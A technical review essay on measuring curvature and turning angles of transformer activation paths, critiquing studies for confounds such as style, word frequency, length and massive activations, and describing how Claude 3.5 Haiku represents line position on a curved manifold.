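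The same table of tests lists ratios of strong to moderate shifts between 1.24 and 1.80, which make the effect look stronger than the p-values do. For negative prompts in Gemma, the ratio for step length is 1.48, although 4,990 is only 5 per cent more than 4,760. The listed ratios are probably averages of the ratios for individual prompt sets. Such averages tend to exceed 1 even when strong and moderate shifts don't differ overall. For example, if one set has a ratio of 2 and another ½, the average is 1.25.

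### Bends and straightenings count alike

Manson concludes that all charged prompts create deviations in κ and step length. This is true, but an absolute difference is above zero whenever two numbers differ, and almost any change of wording will make them differ. If charged wording raised κ at half the positions and lowered it by the same amount at the other half, the mean absolute difference would be large, but the average κ would stay the same.

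The LLaMA results are close to this case. For strongly positive prompts, the mean absolute difference is 0.0085, but the average κ rises by only 0.0005. If both figures cover the same tokens and layers, rises in κ contribute about 0.0045 to the first figure and falls about 0.0040, so the charged words straightened the paths almost as much as they bent them. Manson says the heatmaps show that the same positions "bend harder" under stronger concern, but a larger absolute difference can equally mean more straightening.

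Comparing strong with moderate shifts is better than comparing shifted with neutral prompts, because the strong and moderate versions both replace words. But the strong words may differ from the moderate ones in something other than emotional or moral force, such as how common they are. The tests also pool all seven domains, including nonsense. If nonsense prompts produced differences as large as moral or emotional ones, the signal would have little to do with concern.

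### What step length can explain

The dependence of κ on step length matters most when comparing models. LLaMA's average κ is about 2,000 times Gemma's. Manson describes LLaMA as bending early and strongly, and Gemma as bending only mildly.

The table of tests suggests a simpler explanation, which is that Gemma's steps are longer. The changes in step length are 400 to 600 times larger in Gemma than in LLaMA. The tables do not give the step lengths, but if those also differ by a factor of, say, 500, Gemma's κ would be 500 times lower even with identical turning angles. That leaves a factor of about four for real differences in shape. With equal steps, the formula gives a κ four times higher for a turning angle of about 132 degrees than for one of 90, so Gemma's paths could still be less sharply bent, but not thousands of times less. Multiplying each model's κ by its typical step length would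 remove the units and allow a fairer comparison.

Manson finds that curvature (κ) peaks in early layers, while step length tends to peak in late ones. He suggests that the model first sets a new semantic direction and then elaborates on it. Steps that simply get longer with depth would also produce both patterns, so step length may be the explanation. The early peak also lies in the layers where his inner product, UᵀU, is hardest to interpret.

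Manson explains the correlation of −0.89 between κ and step length in LLaMA with a "representational budget", but the correlation is partly built into the formula for κ. Step length accounts for about 79 per cent of the variation in κ across the 100 prompts, so κ in LLaMA is largely an inverse measure of step length. Steps 0.9 per cent shorter would produce the whole rise in κ for strongly negative prompts, which is the main result.

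Geometry also largely fixes another of the reported correlations. Manson compares each shifted path with its neutral version by cosine similarity and by distance, and finds correlations between the two of −0.95 in Gemma and −0.98 in LLaMA. He concludes that charged wording makes the representation pivot instead of drift. For two vectors x and y of the same length r, with an angle θ between them,

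|x − y| = r√(2(1 − cos θ))

so a lower cosine always means a larger distance. The correlation does suggest that the shifted and neutral vectors have similar lengths, which supports part of his interpretation. But it would be just as strong for two neutral prompts whose vectors had similar lengths.

Manson counts 100 pairs, but 20 sets with four shifted versions each make only 80. The other 20 may be neutral prompts paired with themselves. Those pairs would have a cosine of 1 and a distance of 0, which could further strengthen the correlation.

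### The missing baselines

Manson acknowledges most of the gaps in his evidence. He tested no synonym swaps, scrambled prompts or networks with random weights, so he cannot say what counts as a high or low κ. He says the measures may respond to changes in syntax or vocabulary, and the neutral prompts may not be entirely neutral. He also notes that two small models and 20 sets of short prompts are limited evidence.

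Manson also collected no behavioural data, so this experiment does not show whether the model writes something different, or riskier, when κ is high. κ could warn of risky output in real time only if high κ is linked to riskier output, and Manson's later work on deception needs separate evidence of that link.

He writes that these limitations do not undermine the core findings. That is fair if the core finding is only that κ and step length change when a charged word replaces a neutral one. But the limitations do undermine the claim that the paths bend in response to concern, because a synonym swap might produce differences of the same size.

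### Turning angles for reasoning prompts

The turning angle avoids the problem of scale. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, measured it along layer paths in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They wrote five families of 30 prompts: semantic categories, small variations in wording, analogies, multi-step reasoning and ambiguous words. The angle averaged 41 to 48 degrees for reasoning and analogy prompts, and 15 to 18 degrees for small variations in wording. They suggest that curvature reflects the complexity of the computation.

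This effect is far larger than any in *Curved Inference*. Pandey and colleagues also ran two of the missing kinds of baseline. They passed the prompts through untrained networks and recalculated the angles with the layers in random order. They report that the effects disappeared in both cases.

Shuffling the layers is a weak test. It gives an average angle of 120 degrees whatever the points are, so it tends to remove any difference between two families of prompts, whether that difference came from reasoning, grammar or prompt length. The untrained networks are a better test. They show that the difference depends on training, but not that it comes from reasoning, because a trained network also responds to grammar and prompt length.

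The families probably differ in other ways too. The example of a small variation is "cat" versus "a cat", while an analogy or a reasoning problem needs more words and more complex grammar. For most prompts, Pandey and colleagues averaged all the token vectors at each layer and followed the average from layer to layer. For single-word targets, they used one token's vector instead.

Averaging over tokens can by itself change the turning angle. Suppose each step of a token's path through the layers is the sum of two perpendicular parts of equal size. One part is shared by all tokens and keeps its direction from layer to layer, and the other is random for each token and layer. A single token then has a turning angle of about 60 degrees. Averaging partly cancels the random parts, so the angle falls to about 48 degrees for two tokens and 25 degrees for ten.

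In this example, longer prompts have straighter paths, so averaging would work against the reported result if the reasoning prompts were longer. Real paths may behave differently, and using prompts of equal length would remove any effect of length. Averaging may also help explain why the angles are so small. Di Sipio and colleagues followed single words through base BERT and found few turning angles below 80 degrees.

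Di Sipio and colleagues also mapped the turning angles for every word in a 69-word paragraph about a library. The sharpest bends were at "to", a word with little meaning of its own. "Books", "parents" and "filled" also had large angles, while "the", "is" and "of" had smaller ones. Di Sipio and colleagues suggest that light words can act as critical junctions in the flow of information. This is only one paragraph in one model, but it shows why a sharp bend alone can't identify emotionally or morally charged content.

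### Straighter paths at the end of a sentence

He and colleagues used layer paths to study why sentences end where they do. They propose that a sentence becomes more likely to end as three demands on the listener build up. Memory cost counts unfinished grammatical relations, integration cost reflects the effort of completing relations across intervening words, and semantic mismatch measures how poorly a word fits the words just before it.

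In an abstract simulation, these demands produced segments of sentence-like length, although the simulation was designed so that a segment could end only when all its relations were complete. The demands also helped predict where 50 listeners marked boundaries in recorded speech. An increase of one standard deviation in the memory cost remaining after a word reduced the odds of a boundary there by 31 per cent. The same increase raised the odds by 9 per cent for integration cost and by 16 per cent for semantic mismatch.

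He and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on stories for which other researchers had recorded how long people took to read each word. For each word, they measured curvature as the average of 1 − cos θ over the layer path, and they also calculated the path's length-to-chord ratio. The ratios are comparable because all the paths cross the same number of layers. Both the curvature and the ratio fell at the last word of a sentence and recovered afterwards.

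Layer paths have an advantage over token paths here. The layer path of a sentence's last word does not depend on the first word of the next sentence, which partly determines how the token path bends at that last word.

The three demands do not fully explain the dip. He and colleagues fitted regressions using the demands, the word's position and which story it came from. Adding a variable for whether the word ended a sentence substantially improved the fit for both layer-path measures.

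The result is also evidence against the idea that curvature measures complexity. Readers slowed down most at the last word of a sentence, and integration cost peaked there too. If harder processing bent the layer path, the path should bend most at that word, but it became straighter. However, the model's processing may be hardest at a different word from the reader's.

The dip at the ends of sentences could also be an artifact of averaging the full stop's vector into that of the last word. In the example with shared and random parts, averaging two tokens lowers 1 − cos θ from 0.50 to 0.33 without any change in how the model processes language. Leaving out the punctuation vectors, or comparing the last words of sentences with words before commas, would show how much of the dip this explains. The regressions also did not include word frequency and word length, which may differ at the ends of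 sentences.

### When a model has several residual streams

The argument for layer paths assumes that each token has one running vector. Hyper-connections, a recent change to the transformer, replace that vector with several parallel streams. Each layer takes a weighted mixture of the streams as input and adds its output back to them in different proportions. Another matrix lets the streams exchange content directly. The streams start as identical copies of the token's embedding and are meant to take on different roles during training.

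In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) trained small GPT-style models with four streams and mainly analyzed one with 12 layers and about 120 million parameters. They found that a single stream supplied most of what the layers read, received most of what they wrote, and grew much longer than the others. Direct exchange between the streams largely stopped after the first layers.

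As one of several checks, Alimaskina and colleagues measured the average turning angle of token paths separately in each stream. The dominant stream had the lowest angle over many layers, which they interpret as a sign of a more stable representation. They call this approach the "curved-inference view" and credit it to Hosseini and Fedorenko. The name is easily confused with *Curved Inference*, which measures layer paths and looks for bends rather than straightness.

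Alimaskina and colleagues also trained sparse crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that describe all four streams with one shared dictionary. From layer 4 on, most of the dictionary's entries belonged to the same dominant stream. Curvature therefore agreed with the other measures, but the proportions in which the layers read and write were enough to identify the dominant stream without it.

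The low angle may follow directly from the collapse. A stream that receives little new content stays close to the starting embeddings, which differ from word to word, so its token path should turn by nearly 120 degrees. The dominant stream instead receives most of what attention gathers from earlier tokens. Neighbouring tokens share much of this content, which lowers the average angle.

Alimaskina and colleagues then multiplied each stream's initial copy of the embedding by its own learned scale, so the streams no longer started out identical. The streams' lengths became more equal, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly, from 26.22 to 25.65, on held-out text from the training source. If a stream's turning angle is low because it receives most of the new content, the turning angles should also become more equal across the streams.

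## Style, word frequency and length as rival explanations

Prompts that differ in the concept under study almost always differ in other ways too. Compared with a calm message, an angry one may have shorter sentences, rarer words and different punctuation, and each of these can change a geometric measure by itself. Collecting more prompts of the same kind only makes the misleading difference more statistically certain.

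### Crossing the concept with style

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether threats increase the turning angle of layer paths. The threatening prompts are casual ("Pay up or you'll be sorry") and the harmless ones are formal ("Please remit payment at your convenience"). To separate threat from style, the researcher also needs formal threats and casual harmless requests. With invented numbers, the average turning angles might be:

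| | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 90° | 98° |
| Threat | 91° | 99° |

In the full table, a threat adds 1 degree in either style, while casual wording adds 8 degrees with or without a threat. A researcher who compared only the casual threats with the formal requests would find a difference of 9 degrees and attribute it to the threat.

The effect of a threat may depend on the prompt's style. If the casual threats averaged 105 degrees instead of 99, a threat would add 1 degree in formal prompts and 7 in casual ones. The average of 4 degrees would then be inaccurate for both styles, and the researcher should report the effect for each style separately.

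Ideally, researchers write each scenario in all four versions and calculate the threat effect within each scenario. The scenarios are then the independent observations, not the tokens, since tokens in the same prompt influence one another. If the threat effect varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, 50 scenarios would give a standard error of 0.7 degrees, and an average effect of 1 degree would be hard to distinguish from zero.

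*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) uses 224 prompts, made by writing 14 questions on arithmetic, logic, facts and linguistics in 16 versions each. The versions cover every combination of two options for four surface factors: the paraphrase, the phrasing that restricts the answer, a cluttered preamble and an instruction about the output format. All 16 versions of a question have the same meaning and the same one-token answer. Because every question appears with the same mix of surface features, a difference between two questions can't come from one of them having more clutter.

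This design shows how much the geometry changes when the meaning stays the same, but it doesn't isolate a concept as the threat example does, because an arithmetic question and a logic question still differ in topic and vocabulary. Researchers studying threats could combine the two designs by writing each threat and its harmless counterpart in several surface versions.

Guda recorded the last token's vector for each prompt in 18 models, removed the component along the predicted token's unembedding vector, and looked for the directions in which the remainder varied most across prompts. In the ten instruction-tuned models, the leading group of directions had an effective dimension of about 4, and the next group about 10.5. The preprint describes the leading group as tracking surface form and the next as encoding which question the prompt contains. But within the leading group, vectors for versions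 of the same question were also more closely aligned than vectors for different questions, so that group can't reflect surface form alone.

In a post about this work, Guda reports that paraphrasing, clutter and changes of format hardly altered the variances along the main directions. Using more distinct questions, with the same number of prompts, spread the variance over more directions. These results are reassuring for measures of effective dimension but less informative about turning angles, which depend on the order of the points. The variances can also stay the same when the directions change.

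Style is only one of the properties that need a control:

| Confound | Control | What the control leaves or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Register (formal or casual style) | Cross it with the concept | Styles that the design omits |
| Word frequency | Match the words, or add the frequency of every token in the measure to a regression | Other differences between equally common words |
| Tokenisation | Use words that are single tokens | The results may not hold for rarer words |
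| Number of tokens | Compare texts of equal length | Long and short texts may never overlap |
| Position | Replace words instead of adding or removing them | The new word may bring its own confounds |
| Punctuation and syntax | Use the same sentence frame, and leave out points at punctuation marks | Attention still carries punctuation into later tokens |
| Predictability | Match surprisal and entropy | This may remove part of a real concept effect |
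| Vector length | Rescale all vectors to the same length before taking steps | Any real information in the lengths is lost |
| A few very large coordinates | Leave out the first token, and repeat the analysis without the largest coordinates | The network may need those coordinates |

### Word frequency and tokenisation

A rare word can bend a token path more sharply simply because its vector lies farther from the others. Suppose the vectors of three neighbouring words are unrelated. If all three are equally far from their common centre, the turning angle at the middle word is 120 degrees. If the middle vector's squared distance from the centre is twice that of its neighbours, the angle rises to 132 degrees (cosine −2/3). If it is half that of its neighbours, the angle falls to 109 degrees (cosine −1/3).

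Distances of this kind depend on frequency, at least at the start of the network. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter embedding vectors than rare ones. If the centre is near the origin, a path through the embeddings should therefore bend more sharply at rare words. Charged words are often rarer than neutral ones, as with "decimation" and "regularly" in Manson's prompts.

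Word frequency still matters after the model has taken context into account. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) found that a word's vectors vary more across sentences when the word is frequent. Differences in this spread helped explain where cosine similarity departed from human judgments of word similarity, with a correlation of up to 0.42. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) found that in BERT, cosine underestimates the similarity of frequent words, even between two occurrences of the same word. Both studies measured angles between vectors rather than between steps, but steps are differences between these same vectors.

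Rare words are also more likely to be split into several tokens. Researchers who want one vector per word often average the token vectors, as He and colleagues did, and averaging shortens the result. Averaging two perpendicular vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length 0.71, and averaging three gives one of length 0.58. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) found this artefact in BERT, where averaged word vectors formed clusters, so its main analysis used individual tokens.

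If the vectors are unrelated, averaging the two pieces of a split word halves its squared distance from the centre, which lowers the turning angle at that word from 120 to 109 degrees. Rarity and splitting can therefore have opposite effects on the measure, and the result depends on how often the tokeniser splits the words. Controlling for frequency alone in a regression may not be enough. The regression should also include the number of pieces, with both measures taken for the neighbouring words as well, since each turning angle depends on three points.

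### Length and position

The number of tokens matters most for measures of a whole path. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) measures the directness of token paths in generated solutions, which is the distance between a path's endpoints divided by its total length (the inverse of the length-to-chord ratio). For a path of N independent steps of equal length, directness is about 1/√N, so it would be about 0.10 for a solution of 100 tokens and 0.05 for one of 400. Models tend to write longer solutions to harder problems, so directness would fall with difficulty even if every path were random in this same way.

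The study therefore estimates the part of the geometry that solution length predicts, subtracts it, and relates the remainder to difficulty. It checks the result by repeating the analysis with the 1/√N rule, with logarithms of both quantities, and with solutions of similar length.

The correction for length has to fit the kind of path. For N steps between unrelated points, the endpoints are about one step apart at any text length, so directness (endpoint distance divided by path length) is about 1/N. Dividing by 1/√N would then give 0.10 for the 100-token solution and 0.05 for the 400-token one, so the length effect would remain. Comparing solutions of similar length avoids this problem because it requires no correction formula. The study also sampled every tenth token, and a fair comparison needs the same spacing throughout, since wider spacing removes small detours and shortens the measured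 path.

Adding a word also shifts the position of every later word, as in Pandey and colleagues' pair "cat" and "a cat". If the tokeniser adds no start marker, "cat" is the first token in one prompt and the second in the other. First tokens often have very unusual vectors, so adding "a" is a larger change than it looks. Comparing "a cat" with "the cat" would keep "cat" in the same position.

### Punctuation and predictability

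Style can affect curvature through punctuation. He et al. found that both token paths and layer paths straighten at the last word of a sentence. Casual text often has shorter sentences, so its paths straighten more often per hundred words. If the turning angle fell by 10 degrees at the last word of each sentence, the average would fall by 2 degrees in text with 5-word sentences and by 0.5 degrees in text with 20-word sentences. Researchers can remove most of this effect by measuring only words in the middle of sentences.

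Predictability is a confound because curvature tends to be higher where the model is less certain about the next token, as King and colleagues found. If the threats in the prompt set are worded more unusually than the harmless requests, their token paths might bend more for that reason alone. This effect is likely to be limited, because the correlation between entropy and curvature is about 0.15. In a linear model, entropy one standard deviation higher would predict curvature only 0.15 standard deviations higher at a single token.

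Unlike word frequency, predictability may be part of what the researcher wants to study. A threat could make the next word harder to predict because the conversation could go in several directions. Controlling for entropy would then remove some of the concept's effect. Reporting the result with and without the control shows how much of the difference is associated with predictability, but doesn't establish the direction of causation.

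### "Syntax shouts" and the directions that dominate an angle

Geometric summaries usually use every direction of the residual stream, whatever it represents, so a direction has more influence if the vectors change more along it. Suppose each step has a syntactic part of length 3 and a conceptual part of length 1, perpendicular to each other. The cosine between two steps is then the average of the cosines of the two parts, weighted 9 to 1 because the weights are the squared lengths. Reversing only the syntactic part from one step to the next gives a turning angle of 143 degrees, while reversing only the conceptual part gives 37 degrees.

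Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, provide some evidence that syntax and concepts differ in this way, although their main question was whether whitening the unembedding vectors helps transfer a concept's vector from one language to another. They first found the rotation that best matched the two languages, with and without whitening. As a control, they repeated the whitening with the same variances but random directions.

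Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat plain rotation in 50.3 per cent of the comparisons, and the randomised version did so in 51.0 per cent (p = 0.95 for the difference). The model's own directions therefore gave no detectable advantage. Both versions barely improved the match, by at most about 0.001 in cosine similarity.

Acharya and colleagues then examined where 27 concepts, including male–female, country–capital and verb endings, lie relative to these directions. They estimated each concept from differences between the final-layer activations of paired words, and ordered the directions by the variance of the unembedding vectors along each one. On average, half of a concept vector's squared length lay beyond the directions that account for the first 93 per cent of the variance, compared with 76 per cent for random vectors.

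Concept vectors were clearly closer to the low-variance end than random vectors in 14 of the 17 models. There was almost no difference in two Llama 3.2 models, and in OLMoE the random vectors were closer.

Subtracting the activations of paired words could produce the pattern by itself, because it cancels whatever the words share. Acharya and colleagues therefore also estimated concepts with sparse autoencoders and linear probes, and report the same pattern. The probe evidence is ambiguous, because the probes in Qwen2.5-3B scored only slightly lower than random vectors in the same model (an average of −0.185, compared with −0.175). The score is more negative the less a vector aligns with high-variance directions.

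To find where models encode syntax, Acharya and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from either the top or the bottom tenth of directions, ranked by variance. The top tenth did better in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points, and slightly worse in the other two, both Qwen 2.5 models. Each tenth gave an accuracy of 51 to 64 per cent, compared with 78 to 86 per cent for all directions. Syntactic information is therefore spread over the whole space, though the high-variance directions carry slightly more of it in most models.

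In a further test, adding the high-variance part of concept vectors to the activations disrupted the predictions of one Gemma and two Llama models more than adding the low-variance part did. The difference was not consistent in Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B.

If syntax dominates the directions in which activations move most, a plain turning angle will mostly measure syntax. These experiments make that plausible but do not establish it, because they measure variance in the unembedding vectors, and activations may vary most in other directions. Acharya and colleagues mention this limitation. The concepts tested are also relations between single words, so the results may not apply to sarcasm or veiled threats.

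The results bear more directly on curvature measured with the logit-based inner product UᵀU, because that matrix gives the most weight to the directions that Acharya and colleagues rank first. Their variance matrix is UᵀU apart from a constant, a small correction and the choice of tokens. If UᵀU weights the syntactic direction in the example above ten times as heavily as the conceptual one, the two turning angles change from 143 and 37 degrees to 168 and 12, and the concept hardly affects the measure.

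Using the same sentence frame for all prompts reduces syntactic differences before measurement. A researcher could also measure the path only within directions known to represent the concept, but finding those directions requires labelled examples, and one of the main attractions of curvature is that it doesn't need them.

### Separating angle from vector length

Turning angles don't change when all vectors grow by the same factor, but they do change when only some of them grow. Suppose three successive vectors point in the same direction and have lengths of 10, 20 and 10. The path goes out and straight back, so the turning angle is 180 degrees. Yet after normalisation, the three vectors are practically identical inputs to the next block.

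How much vector lengths vary between texts depends on the model. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that the length of the last prompt token's vector was fairly constant in the middle and late layers of Llama and Qwen models. It varied much more in Gemma, probably because of where that model applies normalisation.

Aparin and Gaintseva also tested whether the length of an activation vector carries information about concepts. They trained linear probes on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The probes used either the original vectors, the vectors rescaled to length 1, or only the lengths. The rescaled vectors worked about as well as the originals, while the lengths alone gave results close to chance. So if a curvature difference disappears after rescaling,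 it is probably not a sign of one of these concepts.

Length still affects what a model writes. In a steering experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each vector to a fixed angle from a concept direction and varied only its length. With strong steering, making the vectors 20 per cent longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the concept scores changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

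A simpler explanation than their suggestion that a longer vector has more room for other information is that later layers add outputs of similar size, which turn a long vector less than a short one. Lengthening the whole vector leaves the proportions of its contents unchanged. Under either explanation, rescaling can remove something that matters for the output, so researchers should report the lengths alongside the angles.

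### When one token outweighs the rest

In many models, a few entries of the residual stream are thousands of times larger than typical ones. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) describes these massive activations as entries that are very large in absolute terms and rare among the surrounding values. They usually occur on the first token or on delimiters. A related phenomenon is outlier dimensions, where the same coordinate is unusually large for many tokens.

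A single coordinate can largely determine a turning angle. Suppose two steps both add 3 to the same outlier coordinate, and their remaining components are perpendicular and have length 1. The cosine between the steps is 9/10, so the turning angle is about 26 degrees. Without the outlier coordinate, it would be 90 degrees.

Massive activations also distort measures of effective dimension. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a lower limit on how much of a text's activations must lie along one direction. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then

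share of the main direction ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. M is then 10,000 and R is 99, so the main direction accounts for at least 99 per cent of the total squared length. The participation ratio would be about 1, even if the other 99 vectors filled dozens of dimensions. Subtracting the average vector first, as PCA does, makes little difference.

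Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the first-layer MLP's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. That token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others. Their entropy measure, which is low when a few directions dominate, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The apparent collapse of the text's vectors into one dimension was therefore largely due to the first token.

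A very long first activation vector can make a token path look straighter. The first step then points almost directly back along that vector, and an ordinary second step is nearly perpendicular to the first step. The first turning angle is therefore about 90 degrees instead of the 120 expected for unrelated points. A ten-token sentence has only eight turning angles, so this 30-degree difference lowers the average by almost 4 degrees.

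For comparison, Hosseini and Fedorenko measured a total fall in average curvature of about 8 degrees in GPT-2 XL. If their average included the first token, massive activations could have contributed to the fall, because they typically appear in early layers and fade in the last ones, just as straightening does. Comparison with an untrained network would not reveal the problem, since massive activations develop during training. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw them emerge in two Pythia models after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and King and colleagues found that Pythia's paths had straightened by the same stage. The timing may be a coincidence, because models learn many things at that stage, but repeating the analysis without the first token would settle whether that token matters.

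Averaging over tokens doesn't remove the problem. At a layer where a massive activation appears or disappears, the first token's step can be far longer than all the other steps combined, so the averaged layer path mostly follows that token. This could affect Pandey and colleagues' averaged paths.

Research from 2026 suggests that newer models will still have massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces these activations to the normalisation and feed-forward weights of a single layer, and finds that they vary little across inputs. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that they emerge at more than one stage in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, so a single layer may not explain every model. Residual connections then carry the large values forward. When researchers removed these connections in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*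 (2026), the values still emerged in early layers but mostly did not spread through the network.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether massive activations, which are very large values in some coordinates, arise because one residual stream has to serve too many purposes. The researchers gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the answer. The large values reappeared in that channel, and became even larger when the researchers pushed it to be sparse. The researchers take this as evidence that the values serve a function. So although leaving the largest coordinates out of a curvature calculation is a useful check on the measure, it does not show that the model could do without them.

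### Why activations crowd into few directions

Even without the first token, activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Bernas and colleagues propose that training produces this anisotropy partly because some words are very frequent. They assume that the vectors for similar content lie near a smooth, curved surface, whose curvature is distinct from the curvature of a path.

A curved surface is almost flat near any given point. On a circle of radius 1, a point on the circle that is 0.1 along the tangent direction lies 0.005 from the tangent line, while one that is 0.5 along lies 0.13 from it. If the vectors of frequent tokens stay close to their centre, most activations during training fall on the nearly flat part of the surface. Updates to a weight matrix depend on the activations it receives, so weights that act on the flat directions get larger updates. The network then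 relies more on those directions, which makes later updates along them larger.

Bernas and colleagues checked the assumption about frequent tokens by tracking each token's embedding during training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from the token's average position. The correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1 in two EuroBERT models, which are multilingual and trained on masked text.

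This evidence concerns a token's starting vector at different stages of training. *Frequency-based Distortions* finds that the vectors of frequent words spread out more across sentences, so the assumption may not hold in later layers, where context has changed the vectors.

Bernas and colleagues also found in ten models that training updates were usually much stronger along the main directions of the activations than along others, especially early in training. This supports the theory's claim that dominant directions reinforce themselves. It is weak evidence for the part about curved surfaces, because each update is an error signal multiplied by the activations. Directions with large activations would therefore tend to receive large updates whether or not the surface was curved.

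Matching the words in two sets of prompts prevents word frequency from creating a difference between the sets. But if frequency helps determine the main directions, which the turning angle weights most heavily, a concept that lies in other directions may still hardly affect the angle.

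## Curved arrangements of concept values and interventions along them

A concept manifold connects the average activations for successive values of one quantity, such as the number of characters in a line, so its curvature is separate from that of any text's token path or layer path. Research on concept manifolds also depends less on curvature values, because researchers move activations along the curve and check whether the output changes as predicted, rather than correlating κ or a turning angle with behaviour. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-supported example. It studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line of text, and also found attention heads that use the curve.

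### Why a bent code can hold more values

Suppose a model has to represent the counts from 1 to 150 with vectors no longer than 1. If the counts lie on a straight line through the origin, they run from −1 to 1 and neighbours are only 0.013 apart, so a little noise is enough to confuse 41 with 42. On a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.042 apart. A second circle, which the counts go round three times, separates them further. If t runs from 0 to 360 degrees as the count rises to 150, each count has the position

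(cos t, sin t, cos 3t, sin 3t) / √2

Every vector still has length 1, but neighbours are now 0.094 apart, seven times as far as on the line. Counts that differ by 50 coincide on the second circle, but the first circle keeps them 1.22 apart. (Because the circles close, 150 ends up next to 1, so a real code for counts would leave a gap.)

The curve has an advantage because vector length is limited. A straight line of the same length would keep neighbours as far apart as the curve does and distant counts even farther apart, but it would need vectors of length 7. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this large a range of lengths causes problems in a transformer. The normalisation before each block would also remove most of the benefit, because it squeezes together the points far out on the line. Using 150 perpendicular directions would avoid long vectors, but it would take up 150 dimensions and make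 41 as different from 42 as from 140.

A compact code of this kind produces a recognisable pattern of similarities. In the example, the cosine similarity between two counts falls from 1 to −0.25 when they are 25 apart, then rises to 0.25 when they are 50 apart. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing. They show that it appears when many values must each be similar only to their neighbours, but there are too few dimensions to achieve this perfectly.

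A bent code also makes it easier to compare two quantities. A matrix can rotate a circle, which shifts every count by the same amount. Let a count i lie at angle iθ and a line width k at angle kθ. After a rotation of the counts by 5θ, the inner product of the two vectors is

cos((k − i − 5)θ)

The inner product is largest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the line width. If both quantities lay on straight lines, it would be proportional to i × k, so it would keep growing with k instead of peaking at the right difference.

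### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

Many documents in a model's training data have a maximum line width. To predict a line break, a model has to infer the length of the current line, the maximum width, and the length of the next word, all in characters, from tokens that come without character counts. In the study's main example, the line is 42 characters long, the limit is 50, and the next word is "aluminum". The word and its punctuation need ten characters, so Haiku should start a new line.

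Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose to line widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to each width by about the third line. To see how, the researchers used a sparse crosscoder with 10 million dictionary entries and drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which entries raise or lower the activity of others on a given prompt. The graph contained entries for the current position, the previous line's width, the remaining space and the planned next word, all leading to the prediction of a line break.

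Ten entries responded to the position in the line, each over a limited range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65, and the ranges widened at higher counts. This overlap suggested that the entries covered a continuous curve in pieces, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual-stream vectors after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six components captured 95 per cent of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve that the ten entries could reproduce closely.

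The plot alone is weak evidence of a compact code. When independent random steps connect 150 points in a very high-dimensional space, the first three principal components also trace a smooth, twisting curve, and the first six capture about 91 per cent of the variance. On such a random path, the similarity between points turns negative with distance but does not become positive again. Gurnee and colleagues found that it does in Haiku's average vectors, and this ringing is better evidence of a compact code than the plot or the 95 per cent figure.

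A linear probe can predict a value accurately even when the values lie on a curve, because the curve can rise steadily in one direction while it bends in others. A regression on the activations after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which alone might have suggested that the counts lie on a straight line.

Interventions provided stronger evidence that these dimensions matter. Removing the count subspace at one early layer made predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues compared this with removing random subspaces of the same size. They also changed the apparent position in the aluminum example by subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average for another:

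new activation = old activation − average for the true count + average for the new count

The researchers made this swap at the last two tokens, in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part altered whether Haiku predicted a line break. This shows that the subspace carries the count, but the swap would work just as well if the 150 averages were unrelated points. Evidence that the order and shape of the curve matter comes from the attention heads.

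### The heads that compare position with line width

An attention head turns the current token's vector into a query and each earlier token's vector into a key. The larger the inner product of the query and a key, the more weight that key's token receives. Haiku represents the line width at the newline tokens, so a head can compare the current position with the width by matching the current token's query to an earlier newline's key.

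Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for each possible position and each possible width, then passed the probe vectors through the heads' query and key matrices. In the heads they call boundary heads, the vector for each position lined up with the vector for a slightly larger width, much like the rotated circle in the example. These heads therefore give more weight to the newline as the end of the line approaches, at any width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer did not produce this alignment.

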